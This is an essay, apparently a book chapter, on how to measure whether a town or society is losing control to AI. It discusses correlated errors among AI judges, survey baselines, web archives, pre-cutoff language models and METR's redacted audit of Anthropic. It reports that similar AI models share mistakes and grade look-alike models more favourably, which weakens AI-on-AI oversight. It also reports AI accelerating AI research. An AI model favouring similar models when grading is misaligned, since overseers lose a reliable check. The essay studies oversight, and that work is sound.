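None of these studies measured whether an institution had lost control. *Who's in Charge?* explicitly excludes most of what matters to the town, because it defines disempowerment by how things turn out for a person rather than by what she is able to do. Losing a skill doesn't count if the person can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The paper's example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. By this standard, the councillors are not disempowered as long as the AI system's budgets match their values, even if they could never produce another budget without it. The town could therefore lose control completely even if the rate of disempowering conversations were low.

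An institution may catch an AI's error even when most of its members would accept it. Suppose seven councillors each ask the same AI adviser about a budget that contains an error, and it tells them the budget is fine. If each independently rejected the answer 20.2% of the time, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chance that at least one would reject it is 1 − 0.798⁷, or about 79%. The chance that a majority would is only about 3%. So someone would often notice the error, but would then have to get the other councillors to look again. Whether that happens depends on the council's rules and habits, which experiments with people working alone can't measure. The calculation also assumes that the councillors judge independently, but real councillors would influence one another, and a convincing explanation might fool all of them.

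Polls are no better at measuring what an institution can do. The nearest question in the February 2026 survey was about confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. About 67% had little or none, up from 62% in 2024. But after a Republican president took office, Democrats became more skeptical than Republicans, reversing the earlier pattern. Many people were apparently judging the politicians in charge, so their answers don't show whether officials could still do their work without AI.

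## What makes a source of evidence independent

Poll answers about the government change with the party in power, and the town's minutes would look the same whether or not the council could still refuse a budget. Better evidence has to come from an independent vantage point, meaning a source that meets four conditions:

1. Its baseline does not move.
2. The path from the fact to the report does not run through the AI systems whose influence is in question.
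3. It has access to what matters, which here means what people could do if they tried.
4. Its results reach people who can understand and use them.

A source can meet three of these and still be nearly useless. Suppose the town hires an auditor who can question anyone, writes every word of her reports and presents them at a public meeting, but each report covers only changes since the previous one. If the town's control falls by 2 points a year for twenty years, she will report twenty small declines but never the total decline of 40 points.

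Suppose a reviewer compares every year with the year before the council's AI budget system arrived, so her baseline is fixed. If she gets her facts by asking the system to list every occasion when the council overruled it, any mistake in the list will still end up in her report, even if she is honest and thorough.

A retired teacher has timed debates from the public gallery for thirty years, using a watch and a notebook. Her notes don't pass through any software, and she can prove that the budget debate shrank from three evenings to twenty minutes. But she can't see from the gallery whether the staff could write a different budget.

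Finally, after a year of work, an accountant establishes that they could not. His report runs to 400 pages of ledger entries, which the councillors can't follow, so they ask the budget system for a summary.

Whether a source of evidence is independent depends on the question. A bank's fraud software may be a good check on the town's payments because it doesn't rely on the budget system, but it is a poorer check on whether people in general are losing control to AI.

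### What ten opinions are worth

Asking ten unreliable AI advisers instead of one helps the resident only if the ten make different mistakes. A mistake that sources share because they have the same origin is called a common error, and statisticians can calculate how much it weakens their agreement as evidence.

Suppose each source's estimate has a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have the correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has the variance

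(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With independent sources, the variance would be just σ²/n. So n correlated sources are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, every source counts in full, and if ρ is 1, all of them together count as one. Ten AI models whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the ceiling: when ρ is positive, the effective number never rises above 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7.

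| Number of sources | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

A thousand more models would therefore add about 0.1 to the resident's 1.6. One person whose errors were as large as a model's but unrelated to the models' errors would add 1, if the resident gave that person's answer enough weight.

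The formula assumes that every pair of sources has the same correlation, and it doesn't account for bias that is the same on every question. If all ten models always overestimated a council's control by 20 points and otherwise erred at random, ρ would be 0 and the formula would give ten independent sources, even though all ten shared the same bias.

### How alike are the mistakes of AI models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the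 same answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Some of the models' shared mistakes probably come from the questions, since people also tend to fall for the same tempting wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

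Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

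One measure of how similar models' mistakes are counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. A study of 130 models using this measure found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though it compared only models from different developers. When models graded other models' work, they also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the study accounted for the graded models' accuracy. If the trend continues, AI systems will become less useful as checks on one another at the same time as people find it harder to check them.

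The correlation ρ measures whether two models tend to be wrong on the same questions, while the 60% from Kim and colleagues measures how often they choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so the 60% can't go into the formula as a ρ of 0.6. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, so both are wrong on 1%. If they always choose the same wrong answer on that 1%, their agreement rate is 100% but ρ is 0. If they instead fail on exactly the same questions but never choose the same wrong answer, the agreement rate is 0% and ρ is 1. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the council could still write its own budget, two wrong answers always agree, so the resident learns nothing from the agreement rate.

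Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation used in the formula. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

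Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which puts the resident's ten models at the top of the range. The two most similar models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from competing companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. When all nine models give a valid reading that most of the hundred people missed, the calculation counts nine shared mistakes. People also share errors, though less often. Kohli estimates that ten people drawn from the same crowd would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the task.

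*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 models had only about two effective votes on tasks of this kind. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the most accurate with weaker but less similar models raised diversity by 25–56%, by the paper's measure, and also raised accuracy slightly. A resident who has already consulted two good AI models should probably look next for a source that works differently, even if it is less accurate.

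### Holding a standard still

People's ratings of their own situation have a different problem. Two people with equally little influence can describe it differently because they expect different amounts. The economist Amartya Sen noted that Kerala, the Indian state where people lived longest, also had by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with poor medical facilities, had one of the lowest.

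*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes, a way to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. People rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several imaginary people, whose situations are the same for everyone. If two people rate the same imaginary person differently, they must be using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust their self-ratings to account for this.

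In one test, people in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also did the same for five imaginary people without clean drinking water. At one extreme, Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and will probably win. At the other, Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence."

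The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election. The order reversed when the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in one of the vignettes. These were pilot surveys of 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones, but the reversal was large.

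The same method could compare a town with its own past. Suppose residents rate their own say over the budget from 0 to 10. They also rate the say of Ana, whose council signs whatever its software drafts, and of Ben, whose council rewrites the budget every year after hearing from residents.

| | Year 0 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Own say | 6 | 6 |
| Ana's say | 2 | 5 |
| Ben's say | 8 | 9 |
| Corrected score | 0.67 | 0.25 |

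In the simplest version of the method, the corrected score is

(own − Ana) / (Ben − Ana)

A score of 0 means residents have as little say as Ana, and 1 means they have as much as Ben. An ordinary poll would show no change over the fifteen years, because residents gave themselves a 6 both times. The corrected score shows that their say has fallen most of the way to Ana's level.

The correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. The second assumption is risky over fifteen years. If "rewrites the budget" gradually comes to mean asking the software for a new draft, the same words will describe a different situation for Ben.

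Vignettes also give people only a fixed baseline for comparison, not information about their own town. A resident who wrongly believes that her council can refuse a draft will place herself close to Ben, and the correction won't fix her mistake.

### Is democracy declining, or are the judges getting stricter?

Political scientists have debated a real case of this problem. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has thousands of experts rate countries on matters such as censorship and election fairness. Its average scores fell modestly during the 2010s, and its researchers reported a worldwide decline in democracy.

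Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked for the same decline using facts that require less judgment, and mostly did not find it. Governing parties lost elections about as often as in the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered.

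They suggest two explanations. Leaders may be weakening democracy in subtler ways that these facts don't show, or the experts may have become stricter after years of alarming news. In the second case,

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

and recruiting more experts would not help, because the shared bias doesn't average out. Little and Meng think that it explains at least some of the gap. V-Dem has a statistical model that adjusts for harsh and lenient experts, and V-Dem uses anchoring vignettes as part of this work, but the model assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time.

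Habituation to AI would probably bias experts in the opposite direction, by making them more lenient. The measurement problem would be the same.

V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024), conceding that if all of a country's experts became stricter together, the model would probably fail to correct for it. But they argue that general pessimism should lower scores everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, scores fell clearly in only 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. In the declining countries, ratings of free expression often fell while ratings of how officials ran elections tended to hold up. Experts who had become more pessimistic might also be expected to lower their old ratings, which they can revise. But fewer than 1.4% changed any rating on the indicators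 examined, and those who did showed no consistent pessimism.

These tests are evidence against a simple, uniform bias. They are weaker evidence against a bias that affects only countries in the news, or against the possibility that experts became stricter without revising their old ratings. Since 2020, V-Dem has taken a more direct precaution by asking new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier years too, going back to 1900. An expert who has just rated her country under a dictatorship is less likely to rate a bad recent year as the worst ever.

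Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues later tested the bias itself in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025). They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half answered a question about the world before rating the democratic trend in their own country, and the others answered in the reverse order. On a scale from 0 to 1, those asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also rated the trend in local restaurants at 0.63, compared with 0.71, a statistically significant difference.

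Thinking about the decline of democracy apparently made experts more pessimistic about restaurants, but not detectably more pessimistic about democracy, the subject they know best. This is mildly reassuring, but answering one survey question is a weak substitute for reading newspapers for ten years, and the results are compatible with an effect on democracy ratings of up to 0.11. Several of the researchers had also written the reply to Little and Meng.

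The factual indicators also have weaknesses. An indicator can be easy to check without measuring democracy. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of whether a country has "democratic" in its name, which North Korea does. More meaningful indicators still require judgment. When two people coded the same elections for one of the datasets that Little and Meng used, they agreed 83% of the time on average. Indicators can also stop being informative once officials know about them. For example, investigators have looked for fraud in the digits of reported vote counts, because people who invent numbers tend to repeat digits, but officials who learn about the test can randomize the digits.

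Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, writes in its measurement guide that judgments are more open to bias, but that objective measures can miss aspects of decline that are hard to measure. In terms of the four conditions, election results have a steadier baseline, while expert ratings have better access. V-Dem seems to have the stronger case when it argues that pessimism does not explain most of the decline in its scores, but neither side can rule out a modest shared bias.

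Factual indicators would measure loss of control to AI less well than they measure democracy. The town could vote out its mayor every four years, which Little and Meng would rightly count as a sign of competition, while the same AI system gave each new mayor much the same budget. We would have to rely more on expert judgment, so the experts' baseline would need more protection from shifting.

A stored copy of an AI model can apply the same standard forever, but that standard may be biased. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) reports that two models rating countries on V-Dem's indicators erred in different directions, one too pessimistic and the other too generous. The models also helped little with countries on which the experts disagreed.

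*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models and finds that every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. V-Dem had published its ratings before developers trained these models, so some of the agreement between the models and the experts may come from memorization. A model that has memorized last year's score will look accurate where the rating hasn't changed but will miss a recent decline. Its agreement with the experts would then not be independent evidence, because it would be repeating their own earlier ratings.

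### What if the starting point was bad?

A fixed baseline needs a starting point, and people disagree about whether it should be the years before AI. Many people would disagree, based on their own lives, with Kulveit and colleagues' claim that societal systems currently serve people fairly well. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. When they accounted for what rich people and organized interests wanted, they found that average citizens had little independent influence. Critics reply that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway, but this agreement does not give average citizens control.

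The town may have been similar. Perhaps homeowners dominated those three evenings of debate and nobody listened to the tenants by the railway. If so, a tenant could reasonably ask what she has lost to the AI system.

A fixed reference point does not have to be an ideal, though this is a good objection to treating the old council as one. Moore and colleagues measured unusual weather against the average temperatures of 1981–1990 without suggesting that those temperatures were ideal. Moses is also a reference point, even though nobody wants to live like him. A record of the old council lets people measure how much the town has changed and then argue about whether the change was an improvement.

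The record might show both gains and losses. Suppose the old council granted 5% of the tenants' requests and the AI system's budgets grant 15%, but the council can no longer produce a budget of its own. The tenants get more of what they ask for, but the town can no longer change course. A single score for "control" would hide this, as would a survey that reported only the average resident's answers.

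The choice of starting year also affects how large a loss appears, as it did with the fish in the Songhua River. Anyone who reports a loss of human control should therefore measure it from more than one starting year and say whose control has changed.

The objection also leaves out the leverage that comes from being needed, which people without influence can still lose. A baseline that recorded only the tenants' influence would show no loss, because they started with almost none. To show the loss of leverage, it would also have to record whether anything in the town would stop if they refused to work.

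## Records, institutions and people that do not depend on AI

Several existing sources might meet the four conditions. A resident of the town could look up old web pages, read surveys that people carried out, rely on outsiders with access to AI companies, or visit a place that still works without AI. Some of these sources are getting weaker, partly because of AI.

### Old web pages and newspapers

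The nonprofit Internet Archive has copied web pages since 1996 and lets anyone read them through its Wayback Machine. If it copied the town's website in 2019, the resident can still find the names of the treasurer and four clerks, and compare their draft budget with the one the council passed. These pages only record what people did, but a five-person finance office whose drafts the council often amended is good evidence that the town could write its own budget at the time.

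The Archive depends on publishers letting it copy their pages, and many have stopped. By January 2026, the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many Gannett newspapers were blocking it or limiting its access, according to Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). They feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive. Internet Archive's *Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* (2026) cites a May count of more than 340 local news outlets limiting its access. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, the computer scientist Michael Nelson calls such archives "collateral damage" in the publishers' fight with AI companies.

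The local papers are the bigger loss for the resident, because few other people write about her council. B.J. Mendelson edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few newspapers left, and he relies on old articles from outlets that have closed. He says his work would be "incredibly difficult" without the Internet Archive, according to *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. If the Archive doesn't copy a page before the paper edits it or shuts down, nobody can make that copy later.

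Keeping these records would cost little, but publishers want protection from AI companies. The Archive has restricted bulk downloading and works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots. These limits also hinder a researcher who wants to compare the websites of 5,000 councils. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks publishers should sue the AI companies and leave the Archive alone. Publishers could also give their articles to a library that kept them closed for ten years. That would protect most of the articles' commercial value, and the delay wouldn't make them less useful as a baseline, since people need a baseline mainly later.

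A resident can read an archived page without relying on an AI system. If she asks a chatbot how the town used to write its budget, the answer may leave out anything the chatbot's developer could not copy.

### Language models trained only on old text

Researchers have also begun to train language models only on text from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call these "vintage" models, a term they take from the researcher Owain Evans. They trained their 13-billion-parameter model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. David Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of Polish from before 1918, describes several others, including Ranke-4B, which has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year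 from 1999 to 2024.

Researchers test whether a model's training data stops at its cutoff date by comparing how well the model predicts text from before and after that date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this in bits per byte, where higher scores mean worse predictions. Talkie scored 1.14 on text from before its cutoff and 1.61 on later text. A score of b corresponds to a typical probability of 2⁻ᵇ for each correct character, so Talkie's fell from about 45% to 33%. For TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model with a cutoff of 1875, the score rose only from 1.65 to 1.96. The small rise could mean that later text leaked into its training data, or that the model predicts all text badly. Leaks can easily happen, for example when a modern edition of an old book includes a new introduction.

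The resident could use a model with a 2019 cutoff to check how unusual her council's arrangement would have seemed that year. The model's standard would stay fixed unless someone retrained it. A series of models with yearly cutoffs, like ChronoGPT, would be more useful because it could show whether AI advisers' baselines shift. If the training method stayed the same, any trend in the models' assessments of the same council would come from the training text. Economists built ChronoGPT for a different purpose, to test financial forecasts with a model that had no training data from the period being forecast.

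These models contain no information about the present, so the resident can't use them to find out whether her council could write a budget today. They are also trained only on what people wrote down and later generations kept. The History LLMs project, in its description on SourceForge, calls its models "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their era. A clerk who quietly delayed the closure of a library probably left nothing for such a model to learn from. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that Talkie's training text ends in 1930 but doesn't all come from that year. Talkie's description of a normal council may therefore combine several periods, including some when hardly anyone could vote.

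Some old-text models also depend on modern AI. Talkie's developers used a modern language model as a judge when training the chat version, according to the notes talkie-lm published with it. The version that only continues text avoids this problem but is harder to question. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese whose developers used a language model to date some of the texts. The paper also explains that a modern model retrained to sound old has no real cutoff, because it retains what it learned earlier.

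A library could keep such a model almost for free. At two bytes per parameter, Talkie takes up about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. It is more urgent to pay for storing dated text from recent years, before AI wrote a large share of new text, so that researchers can train better models on it later.

### Surveys that people carry out

Old records don't cover the present, so someone has to keep collecting new ones. In the United States, the Current Population Survey has asked households about their work since the 1940s, and the government uses it to calculate the unemployment rate. The survey is relevant to human control because people have influence partly through being needed, and it shows how many people still have jobs and what kinds of jobs they have. But it doesn't show whether a finance officer writes budgets or only approves them.

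The survey's response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed (2026), or about 1.14 points a year. At that pace it would have been about 75% in November 2025, but it was 64%, which Brookings describes as the lowest in recent history. In slides from January 2026, the economist Erica Groshen, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes the decline to survey fatigue, worries about privacy and a weaker sense of civic duty, and notes that it is happening everywhere (Groshen, 2026).

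When fewer people answer, an unchanged question can give a changed result. The error from people who don't respond is

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

Suppose a survey asks people whether they could do their job for a month without AI, and the share who say yes is 20 points higher among those who respond than it would be among those who don't. With a response rate of 90%, the survey would overstate the true share by 2 points. If the response rate fell to 64%, the survey would overstate it by about 7 points, so the result would rise by about 5 points even if nobody had become more capable. Statisticians can correct for differences in age or region, but they usually don't know whether people who ignore surveys also depend more on AI.

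The survey is also short of money. According to the Center for American Progress, funding for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) fell by more than 22% between 2010 and 2025 after inflation, and the bureau's commissioner warned that the survey would have to drop 5,000 households. The sample in 2026 was still 60,000 eligible households, the same as in 1981, although the population had grown by 61%. The series has no household data for October 2025 because nobody collected it during the government shutdown that autumn.

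A government can also end a statistical series it finds inconvenient. In September 2025, the US Department of Agriculture announced that it would stop publishing its annual report on food insecurity and stop paying for the data behind it, according to the research group CBPP (2025). CBPP opposes the administration's cuts, and it thinks some statistics were lost for political reasons and others because of understaffing. Whatever the reason, the loss of one series suggests that people could easily lose a measure of their own influence if it embarrassed the government that paid for it.

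The planned repairs have their own risks. The congressional watchdog GAO reports that officials want to let households answer online from 2027, which should raise the response rate and reduce costs, though a lack of money may delay the change. Online surveys are vulnerable to AI respondents. This survey is safer than most because the government chooses the addresses, so a fraudster can't sign up a thousand invented people, but someone in a chosen household could still ask an AI agent to fill in the form.

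Other surveys measure something closer to control. Since 1952, the American National Election Studies have asked people whether they have any say in what the government does. The consistent wording helps in comparing answers over time, but people's idea of "a say" may have changed, so the answers would be more useful if the surveys also included vignettes.

The results of official surveys reach the public. Newspapers report the unemployment rate every month, and summaries usually include a single number like that. A chatbot's summary is less likely to include the fact that a third of the households didn't answer the survey.

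### Going to look

Visits by people are expensive, but a small number of them can expose a large error. For example, the AI-run survey reported that 90% of councils wrote their own budgets, when really 40% did. A university could pick 20 councils at random and send someone to ask the staff who wrote this year's budget. They would find about eight councils that wrote their own. If the survey were right, the chance of finding eight or fewer would be less than one in ten million.

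Twenty visits might take one person two months, but detecting an error of only a few points would take hundreds. The visitor has to choose the councils herself, because a list from the software might leave out the awkward ones. She also needs to talk to the staff, not just read their system's output. The staff's answers are still only their opinions of what they could do.

A local reporter can do the same for one town at a lower cost, as long as a newspaper still pays her. She may also be able to reach people without an AI summarizing her work, by handing out a printed paper or speaking at a public meeting, though neither would help people in other towns much.

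Some countries already have people do the counting where they think it matters. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that voters must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge, and it rejected the voting computers that some districts had used in 2005. Germans still count paper ballots by hand. This takes longer, but anybody can watch. People will still be able to read the court's reasoning when no living voter remembers the computers.

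### METR inside Anthropic

A survey or a visit to the town would not reveal what happens inside an AI company, but the nonprofit METR was able to look inside one in 2026. METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at the company for eleven weeks, until the end of October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, training and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

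METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that its main measure, an index that combines benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9.

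METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers had seen early signs that it might soon. This finding matters more for human control than the speed does, because it means Anthropic still needed its researchers, who could in principle refuse to continue.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that access to Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. Someone who looked only at the released models could still make that argument.

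METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a much smaller number. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

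The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because a company worried about the pace of AI should not publish information that would increase it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive explains.

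METR negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and to say whether its findings depended on that material. Otherwise, readers would have assumed that the published evidence was all the evidence for those findings.

### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges argues that METR can't be one because it has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and its staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

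Some events during the assessment support this criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

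However, METR published a conclusion that went further than Anthropic's public statement had, and stated plainly what the company had removed. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have done either. But the next company may choose an evaluator that complains less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This sensible rule doesn't cover friendships, future jobs or the company's power to end the visit.

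Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used in the assessment mostly to analyze data, so Claude helped process the evidence about its own influence. This would be a bigger problem if Claude had also chosen the evidence. A human evaluator can redo Claude's calculations, and the interviews didn't depend on them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, raises a more basic difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). An auditor normally checks a clear claim by an agreed method, but AI companies don't yet make such claims about losing control of their systems. Evaluators therefore have to use their judgment, and outsiders can't improve the methods if they never see the evidence. On this view, a second team inside Anthropic would help less than publishing more of what the first one saw. A second team would show whether other people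 drew the same conclusion, but both teams would start from Anthropic's records, so any mistakes in those records could mislead both.

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the unredacted report. Legislators could then read the evidence without revealing it to rival developers, though they would need staff who understood it. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted parts after two or three years, when they would be less useful to competitors.

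The main finding reached the general public within hours. The one-sentence description of the Associated Press story on the Scripps News site gives the doubled speed and calls METR independent, but omits the range and the redactions. A chatbot that had only this sentence would state the finding with more certainty than METR did.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

METR has also run one of the few experiments that compare people working with and without AI on their real jobs. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the programmers estimated that AI had reduced their working time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, as Willison reported at the time.

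The result shows that people who know their work very well can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. They needed a comparison with work done without AI to find out. The result is not evidence about today's tools.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 but soon had trouble maintaining the comparison. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

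| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but both intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving was larger, because many developers refused to take part if they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One never finished any of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Another compared working without AI to walking across the city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less patient with working without AI.

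An experiment can miss a large part of AI's effect if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If she withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment measures a saving of 10 hours out of 70, or 14%.

Within about a year, the developers had lost the desire to program by hand, although they still had the ability as far as the experiment could tell. This makes the comparison less reliable, because volunteers who still work without AI are no longer typical of developers. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might bring back some of those who don't want to work without AI. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but it would then be studying work that the developers had not chosen.

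Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, workers said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and looking back they put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3. METR's experiment found that AI slowed people down during that period, but it studied different people and measured time rather than value. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier experiment, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious.

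### Towns and countries with little AI

A whole town that works without AI would be a better comparison than a few programmers. Suppose a town uses an AI system for twenty years, and a score for its control over its budget falls from 100 to 60. Over the same period, the score for a similar town without AI falls from 100 to 90 because the national government takes over some of its powers. The 30-point difference between the declines is an estimate of how much control the first town lost because of the AI system.

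This estimate is right only if the first town would have changed as much as the second did without AI. Towns that avoid AI may be smaller, poorer or more suspicious of outsiders, and these differences could also affect their budgets. AI may also influence the second town more than it appears to, since its councillors read the same news and may ask chatbots how to vote. If AI caused half of the second town's decline, the true effect on the first town would be 35 points.

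Comparisons between countries have the same problem on a larger scale, because countries that use little AI usually differ from those that use a lot in income, education and government. These comparisons work best when similar countries choose different rules. Researchers could compare Albania, which is moving public tenders to AI, with a neighbor that leaves them to officials. They would have to start soon to learn what both countries were like before the change.

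Communities that reject a technology on principle are more stable. Amish churches in North America decide which technologies their members may use, and they have kept many skills that their neighbors have lost. They can show that a way of farming or building is still possible. But their members sell in the same markets and live under the same laws as everyone else, so they can't show how a modern state would work without AI.

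A government could deliberately create a comparison by paying for some towns to keep writing their own budgets without AI. Five finance staff at €50,000 each would cost a town €250,000 a year, so 20 towns would cost €5 million. These staff could also train people elsewhere. If only the towns with the least to gain from AI volunteered, the comparison would fail as METR's did, so a lottery among a wider group of applicants should decide which towns kept their staff. Residents would then have to accept that their town might get a worse or slower budget for the benefit of other towns. The spending would also be hard to defend every year to people who wanted the money for a school.

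### Comparing the candidates

The table rates each source against the four conditions. The ratings are rough, and they assume that someone maintains the source.

| Source | Fixed baseline | Free of the AI in question | Shows what people could do | Reaches people who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web archives | Yes | Yes, for older pages | Indirectly | If they look |
| Old-text models | Yes, but mixed periods | Mostly | No | If they ask |
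| Official surveys | Weakening | Mostly | Indirectly | Yes |
| Visits and reporters | If they keep notes | Yes | Partly | Mostly locally |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, from 2024 | Partly | Partly | The conclusion does |
| Places with little AI | If they stay that way | Mostly | Yes | If someone studies them |

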